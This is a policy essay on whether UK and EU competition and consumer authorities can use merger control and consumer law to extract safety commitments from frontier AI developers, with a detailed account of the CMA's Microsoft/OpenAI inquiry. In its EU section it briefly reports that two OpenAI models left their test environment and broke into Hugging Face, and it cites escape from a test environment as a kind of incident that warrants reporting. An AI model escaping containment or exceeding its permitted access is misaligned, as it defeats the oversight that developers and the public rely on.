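# Competition law as leverage over frontier AI partnerships in the UK and the EU

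## The partnerships, the authorities and the question of safety

Competition law keeps companies from escaping competition by buying their rivals, shutting them out of a market or agreeing with them not to compete. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it, along with much of consumer law. In the European Union (EU), the main enforcer is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which also enforces the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest online platforms. Over the past three years, both authorities have examined deals between large technology companies and the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

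The authorities examined these deals for their effect on competition. Some people worried about the dangers of AI now ask whether the authorities could use the same powers to get developers to make binding promises about safety. These developers build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The most capable are called frontier models.

### The parts of an AI partnership

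An AI partnership is a lasting arrangement, short of a full takeover, in which a large technology company and an AI developer share some mix of money, computing power, licences, distribution and staff. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update on its review of the sector, counts more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or the chip maker Nvidia.

Investment is the simplest part of a partnership. Amazon, for example, completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. A computing contract gives the developer access to the specialised chips it uses to train and run its models, usually through the partner's cloud service, which rents out computers over the internet. If the investor is also the cloud provider, part of the investment returns to it as fees. A licence may allow the technology company to build the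 developer's models into its own products, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's models in Office, Windows and its search engine Bing. Under a distribution agreement, the partner offers the models to its business customers. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for example, offers Anthropic's models alongside Amazon's own. The partner may also hire the developer's staff, either in addition to these arrangements or largely in place of them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the developer Inflection AI to lead a new consumer AI team, and it hired other Inflection staff too. Partners may also agree on exclusivity or priority. In April 2024 OpenAI's models were available only from OpenAI itself and through Microsoft's cloud.

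A developer accepts such terms because it can seldom get the same resources elsewhere. Chips were scarce when the CMA looked at the market, and only a handful of firms could rely on their own computing power. Skilled staff were also expensive. According to press reports that the CMA cited, OpenAI had offered Google researchers up to $10 million a year. The partner also brings customers whom a young company would need years to win. The CMA accepted that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers, but it worried that the largest companies could use their hold over computing power and customers to dictate terms, and could use partnerships to suppress a future rival. It added that some deals may have been structured to stay outside merger control.

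This dependence matters for safety as well as for competition. A developer that cannot train its next model without the deal has a lot to lose if an authority delays or blocks it. The review also involves the developer's larger partner, which has many other businesses to protect.

### The competition powers

Four legal powers are relevant to these partnerships. Merger control allows an authority to examine a deal that gives one company control of another, or in the UK merely material influence over it, and to block the deal or attach conditions if it threatens competition. The rules on abuse of dominance forbid a company with market power from using it to shut out rivals or exploit customers. In the UK, the CMA can also designate a very large firm with entrenched market power in a digital activity as having strategic market status, and then write binding rules for that firm. The ban on anti-competitive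 agreements covers arrangements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring consumers enough benefit.

Safety appears in none of these descriptions, and the CMA has been open about that. It began its review of foundation models in May 2023, after a government White Paper had asked regulators to consider how to support AI in line with five principles, the first of which was safety, security and robustness. The CMA's case page for the review, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), describes the authority's mandate in terms of open and competitive markets, protection from unfair behaviour, and room for innovation. In its 2024 update, the CMA wrote that its principles for the sector covered only competition and consumer protection because its remit did, and it listed safety, with data protection and intellectual property, among the subjects "not directly within" its field.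 The word "directly" leaves some room, since a measure to protect competition can change how a developer handles safety. The dispute is over how far an authority may intend that effect.

### Safety commitments and leverage

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about the dangers of its models. Such promises vary a good deal in what they cost the developer and in how easily an outsider can check them. Four examples cover most of the range:

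- Outside testing before release. The developer gives an independent body access to a new model before customers get it, with enough time for the testers to find dangerous abilities and for the developer to act on the findings.
- Incident reporting. The developer tells a public authority, within a fixed time, when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it, for instance by breaking out of a test environment.
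- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards, so the developer promises to protect them against theft to a stated standard.
- A halt at a set danger level. The developer names in advance a level of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, and promises to stop development there until it has adequate safeguards.

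An official with no technical training can check whether a developer handed over a model by an agreed date. Checking the security of weights takes specialists with access to the company's systems. A promise to halt is the most demanding, because somebody has to measure the dangerous ability, the developer has to give up revenue while rivals carry on, and the promise has to last for years and cover models not yet designed.

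An authority has leverage over a company when it can get the company to do something because it can withhold, delay or impose something the company cares about. It does not need a legal power to demand the act itself. For example, if a developer needs an investment to close before its money runs out, and an authority can take months to review the deal, the developer might offer outside testing that the authority could never have ordered, in the hope of easing the review.

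A company's alternatives limit the leverage an authority has over it. It can abandon the deal, redraw it so that it falls outside the rules, or keep its product out of the country. The last is a real concern in Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation. The percentages show that companies do hold models back, but they do not establish why, since a company may also launch late in a smaller market for commercial reasons.

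### Safety law in the EU

Leverage matters less where an authority can order what it wants, as the Commission now partly can in the EU. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It contains rules for "general-purpose AI models", in practice foundation models. Their providers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this class. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these providers must deal with risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

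Article 55 of the Act imposes duties close to three of the four example commitments. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Article does not require outside testers in every case, or require providers to name a danger level at which they will stop. The closest equivalent to a stopping point is in a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Companies may decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

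These duties have bound providers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It may now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Yicai journalist 高 in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models that have not yet been released.

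Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to demand information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests to model providers, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their paperwork in order. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

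The Commission's strongest remedy is to take a model off the market. On 11 September, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) remarked in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

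The Commission may be able to do only some of this in practice. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The episode is a poor test of the Commission's enforcement powers, which were still weeks away, but it is a fair measure of how little the duties achieved without enforcement.

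### The missing statute in the UK

The UK has the expertise to assess frontier AI but lacks the powers to regulate its safety. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, employs more than 100 technical specialists who test the most advanced models, but it depends on the developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. They warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents, and offers no remedy when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The ten gaps they listed include the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and the power to restrict or halt deployment.

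A ministerial statement from the month before shows what consent means in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), then minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had worked for several weeks with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for the Institute to the most powerful models before release. The talks, which ran from a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York, succeeded, and the Institute went on to test models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With a legal right to test, the government would not have had to negotiate to keep this access.

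Ministers have nevertheless put off a dedicated AI law. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. Ministers replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

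Burnham took a graver tone before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and that the government has set no timetable for a bill.

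*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the transcript published by the chair of the business committee, also touches on the limits of voluntary openness. Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had themselves said that intervention was needed.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could change the position somewhat. It sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and on 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to improve understanding of how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith reads the clause far more broadly,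 as a discretionary power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and to punish those that refuse. The bill would reach these companies through their customers, so if an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The clause's effect will depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill, and Burnham conceded that it does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

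That leaves the UK with one public body that understands the models but cannot require access to them, and another, the CMA, that can block a merger, fine a company and write rules for it but has no mandate on safety. Using the CMA appeals to people who expect AI to develop dangerous abilities before a statute is in place, because its powers already exist and cover American companies that do business in Britain. The case for using competition powers is weaker in the EU, because the Commission can already act directly on testing, incidents and security. Competition powers would add most there in obtaining a promise to halt. In both the UK and the EU, the obstacle is that a public body may use a power only for the purposes for which the law grants it. Can competition authorities obtain safety commitments within that limit, or can they address only questions about markets?

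## The CMA's foundation model reviews and its consumer powers

The CMA opened its review of foundation models in May 2023. In the launch document, it chose three subjects: competition among developers, the effect of their models on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. It left out issues that other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with, including jobs, privacy and intellectual property. It also left out the risks of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and "wider issues of AI alignment" (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) for the same reason.

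The CMA excluded AI alignment from its review, except for the parts that touched on consumer protection. It planned to ask whether the market was producing "accurate and safe foundation models" in line with companies' duties under consumer law. The review therefore covered safety only where an unsafe model might mislead or mistreat a customer.

### The powers of a market review

In the review, the CMA studied the sector without accusing any company of wrongdoing. It read existing research, sent short information requests to AI laboratories, their suppliers and their customers, and held meetings. It heard from more than 70 interested parties for its initial report, published in September 2023. Such a study can lead to guidance for companies, recommendations to the government or a decision to examine a problem further. To impose an order, the CMA needs to use one of its formal powers, such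 as a market investigation, a longer inquiry in which an independent panel can impose remedies on a whole market. The CMA was running a market investigation into cloud services at the same time as the review.

The review's principles are therefore not binding. The CMA "urged" firms to align their practices with them, but firms broke no rule by ignoring the request.

A review still gives the authority some leverage. The CMA warned everyone who replied that it might use their information under its competition or consumer powers, or pass it to another enforcement authority, so a laboratory that answered questions about its contracts was also supplying material for a possible case. Companies also learn from a published review where the authority will look next. In its *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), the CMA announced that it would step up its use of merger control on AI partnerships,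 and merger cases followed.

This kind of pressure fades if the authority turns to other work. The CMA promised a further update for autumn 2024, but in September 2025 the last entry in the timetable on its case page was still the technical report of April 2024.

### Three risks and six principles

In September 2023, when about 160 foundation models existed, the CMA saw vibrant competition in parts of the market, including model development. It suggested that markets that worked well might be best left alone. By April 2024 more than 330 models were known, but the CMA was more worried because a handful of large technology companies now had a presence at most levels of the business, from computing power to finished products.

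The CMA named three risks. A company that controls chips, data or skilled staff might keep them from rivals that want to build their own models. A company with a strong position in office software or mobile phones might steer customers towards its own model, for instance by installing it in advance. Partnerships might extend the largest companies' existing power. Because of this last risk, the CMA counted the 90-odd deals described earlier and complained that some companies may have structured theirs to avoid merger rules.

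The CMA also said it would be most concerned about partnerships in which one side controls something developers need, the models are highly capable, one side has power in the markets where businesses will use the models, or one side gains influence over how the other develops them. The CMA chose these features for competition reasons, but someone concerned about safety would pick out many of the same deals. The most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous, and a partner that influences a developer's models may also influence how carefully the developer tests them.

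The six principles describe the market that the CMA would like to see. In a strategic update on its AI work later that April, the CMA (2024) gave their content roughly as follows:

- Access. Developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restrictions, and being first does not give a company a lasting hold on the market.
- Diversity. Customers can find a variety of models, both open-source and closed, from companies with different business models.
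- Choice. Customers can decide how to use the models, switch between providers and take their data with them.
- Fair dealing. Companies do not tie or bundle products, or favour their own, in ways that harm competition, and do not use partnerships to shield themselves from rivals.
- Transparency. Consumers and businesses have the right information about the risks and limitations of models.
- Accountability. Developers and the businesses that deploy their models answer for what the models produce.

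Access, diversity, choice and fair dealing are about rivalry between companies. Only transparency and accountability come near to safety.

### Safety as somebody else's job

The CMA plainly chose to leave safety out of its foundation model reviews and kept to that choice, explaining it each time it published. At the launch in May 2023, it wrote that other regulators and the government were considering safety. It repeated this in its initial report that September, seven months before the update paper's remark about its remit.

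In its update paper, the CMA argued that healthy competition gives companies a reason to improve safety, accuracy and reliability, and that well-targeted safety measures can strengthen competition by raising customers' confidence. It also feared rules so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply, and it backed a House of Lords committee that wanted market competition to be an explicit aim of the government's AI policy. The CMA would therefore probably look hard at a costly safety commitment before encouraging it, since a small developer might be unable to afford what Microsoft or Google could.

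The CMA's own evidence only partly supports the hope that competition will produce safety. Companies and researchers consulted for its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) said that clients and investors pushed developers to publish figures on performance and accuracy, but that developers felt less pressure to disclose their models' weaknesses. This is unsurprising, because customers pay for correct answers and notice wrong ones, but have little reason to pay extra for protection against a danger that would fall mainly on strangers.

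The diversity principle may conflict with one of the four example commitments, the security of model weights. The CMA wants the market to sustain open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, and publishing weights makes protecting them from theft pointless. One developer told the CMA that bad actors can remove the safeguards from an open model more easily, and that nobody can monitor a model running on a bad actor's own hardware. Another participant replied that openness invites outside scrutiny, which helps users understand a model and report its faults. The CMA concluded that open and closed models both carry risks and need safeguards. It did not say which abilities, if any, would make a model too dangerous to publish, and it read its remit as not requiring it to.

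### What the CMA meant by transparency and accountability

Under these two principles, the CMA was mostly concerned with risks to customers' decisions. Models "hallucinate", or produce convincing but false answers, and companies may also use them to manipulate people. In its technical report the CMA cited an official survey in which only 17% of adults thought they could often recognise when they were using AI. Researchers at Stanford University gave companies that put models in front of the public an average score of 85% for telling people that they were dealing with one. Yet developers reported that users relied too heavily on the answers even where the company had added a disclaimer.

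The CMA also wanted companies to share information with each other. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model cannot judge the dangers unless the developer discloses something about the training data and methods. Developers were willing to share some kinds of information but withheld others for competitive reasons. If they shared more, information about a model's known dangers would at least reach paying customers, though not a public body.

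On accountability, the CMA wrote that it "would like to see" companies find weaknesses through red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to expose its faults) and human review, and let users report bad outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had argued that regulators should make companies use measures that pass on critical information and give people redress. The CMA only urged companies to act, but it also reminded them that they were already subject to UK consumer law, which it could enforce with sanctions.

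### The law on misleading consumers

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a trader must not give consumers false or misleading information, or leave out information they need, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision may be to buy a product, keep paying for it or cancel. Older legislation requires contract terms to be fair.

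Before April 2025 the CMA had to persuade a court that a trader had broken consumer law. The Act now lets the CMA make that finding itself, order compensation and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, fine the trader up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, the maximum fine would be tens of billions of dollars.

The fines so far are far below that scale. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026), who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, counted 20 investigations in the first eighteen months. Between April and October 2026 the CMA settled seven cases, ordered more than £2.3 million in redress and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. Most of the targets were ordinary traders, including a gym chain, a car park operator and a driving school, and the usual complaints were hidden charges and fake reviews.

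One of the 20 cases concerns an AI product. According to the case page, the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the authority began investigating on 27 July 2026 how the company had told customers about changes to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions. From January 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, Microsoft automatically gave existing subscribers new features, including its AI assistant Copilot, and raised prices. The CMA is examining whether the company misled people about this and about their other options, and planned to spend the rest of 2026 gathering evidence. The firm considers the case one of the first to apply UK consumer law to the launch of an AI product, but the dispute is about price and choice, and would be much the same if the new features had not used AI.

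### AI agents and the launch of Muse

The CMA has come closer to addressing safety in its work on AI agents. In its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, it told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. They should test an agent before deploying it, have a person check its decisions and correct faults quickly. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the law behind it is. The CMA warned that a business may break that law if it neither trains its agent properly nor checks that the supplier has done so. A business that takes this seriously will ask the developer questions it might not otherwise have asked.

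The guidance was mainly for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. By the autumn, technology companies were about to offer British consumers personal agents, which act on the user's behalf. The CMA prepared for this through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which it works with the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement of 30 October, set out how existing law applies to such agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) members wrote jointly to ministers, describing what they expected of companies bringing these agents to market. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quoted their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

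Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. In a statement the same day, the CMA (2026) wrote that suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limitations when they sign up, and give them the right information again while they use it. Users must be able to easily control what the agent can see and how much it does without asking. The CMA reasoned that suppliers will always know far more about the risks than their customers, so they must understand those risks, act on them, and put "the safety, security and interests of their customers" at the centre of design. These duties go beyond honest labelling, and the language is strong for an authority that had left safety to others three years before. The statement concerns the safety of customers, who might lose money or private data through an agent's mistakes.

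The episode is also a small example of leverage over a product launch. Meta told the CMA of its plans, the two sides talked for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA opened no case and imposed no fine. It did not publish a list of the changes, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much Meta gave up. The talks are continuing.

### The Italian case against DeepSeek

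Italy has gone further than the UK in addressing model errors. In June 2025, the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened proceedings against the Chinese developer DeepSeek because it suspected the company had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false information. DeepSeek offered binding commitments to improve the warnings, and the authority closed the case without ruling that the company had broken the law.

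The case matters here because the authority used general consumer law to obtain a commitment from a foreign AI developer about a technical weakness. It could do so because false answers harm the people who read them, and because a warning is easy to add and check. A clearer warning may make users more careful, but evidence the CMA collected on disclaimers suggests that many will still trust the answers.

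### Applying consumer law to safety commitments

The CMA can use consumer law to penalise developers for false or exaggerated claims about safety. For example, a company might advertise that independent experts tested its model before release when they did not, or had it for only an afternoon. If the claim was likely to sway ordinary customers, the CMA could treat it as misleading and fine the company. It could do the same for a false claim about security. Since the UK has no frontier AI statute, consumer law gives voluntary promises a legal force that they otherwise lack.

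The CMA would have trouble using the power in this way. Developers make their most important safety promises in long technical documents, which few subscribers read, so it would be hard to show that a broken promise had affected anyone's decision. The CMA would also need specialists to prove that a claim about dangerous abilities was false. In April 2024 its data and technology unit had more than 80 people, including data scientists, behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists. Some had expertise relevant to AI and its implications for consumers and competition, but that does not necessarily include knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute has the right specialists, but it sees the models only with the developers' consent. Strict enforcement might also lead developers to promise less, or in vaguer terms. The ban on leaving out important information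 would only partly correct for this, because it covers what customers need to know for their own decisions.

Consumer law is much less useful for making a developer do something than for making it describe honestly what it does. The CMA can expect a company to test its own agent for compliance with consumer law, but it has no power to make the company give outside testers access to a model. It might oblige a developer to tell customers about a fault that affects them, but not to report a near miss to a public authority. If a model's weights were stolen, the public would be in danger but ordinary subscribers would notice no change in the service, so the CMA would have little to object to unless the company had lied about its security.

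A settlement could go slightly beyond these limits. A developer under investigation for exaggerating its model's reliability might offer an independent audit to close the case, and the CMA could reasonably accept, because an audit would help prevent further exaggeration. An offer to stop training at a set danger level would be unrelated to the complaint and would concern models that have no consumers yet. Consumer law applies when a company deals with the public, and a developer can train a model, use it internally and sell access to other businesses without doing so.

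## How much control makes a partnership a merger: Microsoft and OpenAI

Merger control gives the CMA more leverage over an AI developer than consumer law does, but the CMA first has to establish that there is a merger. It spent 15 months on this question with Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded in March 2025 that their partnership did not qualify as a merger.

### The three levels of control

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". Two enterprises must have ceased to be distinct, meaning they have come under common ownership or control. In addition, either the target's UK turnover must exceed a set threshold or the companies must together supply more than 25% of some product or service. If the companies have already completed the deal, the CMA must also act within a time limit.

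Control in this sense starts well below ownership. UK law has three levels:

- Material influence. One company can influence another's policy to a significant degree, for instance by vetoing proposals, but cannot decide it. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), a stake of 25% or more generally counts, and a smaller one can count if it comes with something like a board seat.
- De facto control. One company can determine the other's policy without having a majority of the votes. A shareholder with 40% might manage this if the other shareholders are scattered and seldom vote.
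- Legal control. One company has a controlling interest in the other. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, puts the mark at 50% of the shares.

Many other merger regimes, including the EU's, apply a higher threshold called "decisive influence". The Commission also looked at Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and did not find a merger.

The CMA decides case by case which level a company has reached, looking at how the relationship works in practice as well as at the contracts. Votes and board seats are the usual evidence. A supplier or lender can also gain influence if the target depends on it, so computing contracts matter for AI developers. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had spent several years testing the limits of material influence through minority shareholdings, and that the AI partnerships let it consider contracts. In an earlier case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI,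 the CMA asked whether a computing contract makes the developer so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence or control the developer's commercial policy.

A company that already has material influence creates a new merger if it gains de facto control, and another if it later gains legal control. Otherwise, it could take a small stake that raised no concerns and later take over the business without a review. Gaining de facto control also changes the danger to competition, because the partner can then decide what the target does. With only material influence, it has to persuade or press the target, which may refuse and go on competing.

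The CMA accepts that material influence can be slight or strong, but a company that moves from slight to strong influence stays within the same level of control and so does not create a new merger, however much it has invested.

### The four-month limit

At the end of its initial review (phase 1), the CMA decides whether to refer a deal for an in-depth investigation (phase 2). If the companies have already completed the deal, the CMA must refer it within four months of completion, or of receiving notice of the material facts if that came later.

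The time limit on review protects companies from having to unwind a business years after they combined it. It suits a takeover, which happens on a known day. But a partnership may begin with a modest investment in a company that has few customers and become important only years later, after the time for reviewing the original influence has run out.

### The investments and the crisis of November 2023

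Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), lists three further rounds: an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed but substantial sum in October 2024. In total, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was OpenAI's largest investor.

OpenAI was a "capped-profit" company, and Microsoft did not get ordinary shares for this money. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that went to the non-profit that had founded the company. The non-profit's board controlled the company's strategy and management.

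The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. The next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join, and that evening OpenAI's management announced Altman's return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board's three independent members, left as part of the settlement.

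These events prompted the CMA's inquiry. The CMA thought Microsoft's part in Altman's return might show that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control, which could harm competition in several ways. Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models, which many people then regarded as the best available, from rival cloud providers and makers of competing office software. OpenAI was also a potentially important buyer of computing power, so other cloud companies could lose a customer because of its tie to Microsoft. The two companies also competed directly in models and chatbots.

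According to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023, formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. The law firm Macfarlanes points out in *Open and shut?* that the merger inquiry technically took one day. The CMA had done the work in the preceding 15 months, when it demanded information from both companies and read large volumes of their internal documents. It grouped the evidence into investment and governance, computing supply, and intellectual property. At the companies' request, it deleted many of the details from the published version.

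### Investment and governance

Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor, and under the 2023 agreements it could not appoint a director. Earlier agreements had let it appoint one to the non-profit's board, but it never did. After the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

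In practice Microsoft had more influence than these terms suggest. The CMA found from internal documents that Microsoft engaged regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. However, OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft's money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks. The non-profit's board had grown from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, most of them independent.

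The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the November crisis. The board had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing Altman and gave it less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Afterwards Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's offer to employ him and OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition, and the directors consulted Microsoft about the new board only indirectly, through Altman.

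The hour's notice is good evidence against control, since a company that determined OpenAI's policy would probably have learned earlier that OpenAI was changing its chief executive. Altman's reinstatement is harder to interpret. The staff's threat to leave was credible largely because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and few other companies could have offered to hire an entire AI developer's staff. The CMA treated this as influence rather than control because the staff had their own reasons to want Altman back.

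### Computing power

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The CMA concluded that this gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had also limited what OpenAI could sell, and which companies it could work with if they used a cloud other than Microsoft's Azure.

The two companies changed these terms in January 2025. Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft chose not to supply. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed the Stargate Project, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States.

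Microsoft remained the exclusive provider of computing for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The CMA therefore saw the loosening as partial, and found that Microsoft could still use its supply of computing to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

### Intellectual property

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, including one for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI kept the right to use that technology. Both companies could sell products based on it, subject to restrictions, and each shared revenue with the other.

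The CMA looked for cases in which Microsoft had used its rights to steer OpenAI's business. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI raised with Microsoft a proposal to collaborate with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product through the API instead. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with the deal in the end.

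Other examples pointed to OpenAI's independence. According to Microsoft, OpenAI decided for itself to make ChatGPT work with Google Drive, a competitor of Microsoft's OneDrive, and it launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. OpenAI also decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

### Why the influence fell short of control

The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. It did not find that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had found new investors, new sources of computing power and new commercial partners, in ways that did not always suit Microsoft.

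The CMA could have sent the case to phase 2 without proof of control, as long as it believed that Microsoft "may" have gained control and that competition might suffer as a result. It concluded that the evidence did not meet even this standard.

Macfarlanes concludes that examples of a developer acting against its investor's interests will be important evidence in future cases. A technology company that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to let its partner do so occasionally.

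The January 2025 changes were particularly important because the CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" had de facto control, and so judged the partnership on terms that the companies had loosened only six weeks earlier. The CMA did not say whether it would have found control under the old terms, or whether Microsoft might have had control in 2023 and since lost it. Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation.

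The companies' accounts of the relationship also shifted. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. But in September 2024 it described the levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of Microsoft using those levers. In October it added that Microsoft had an incentive to exploit OpenAI's planned restructuring to increase its influence. A developer can therefore have its own reasons to help an authority investigating its partner, and can supply evidence the partner would not volunteer.

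Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. The admission did it little harm because the CMA could no longer review influence that old, and the longer Microsoft had held it, the easier it was to argue that nothing had changed.

### The missed chance to review the 2019 deal

Material influence is normally enough for a merger review, but the CMA explains in a footnote to its 2025 decision that it could no longer claim jurisdiction on that basis because too much time had passed. It had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating, because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and the new agreement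 had not changed that.

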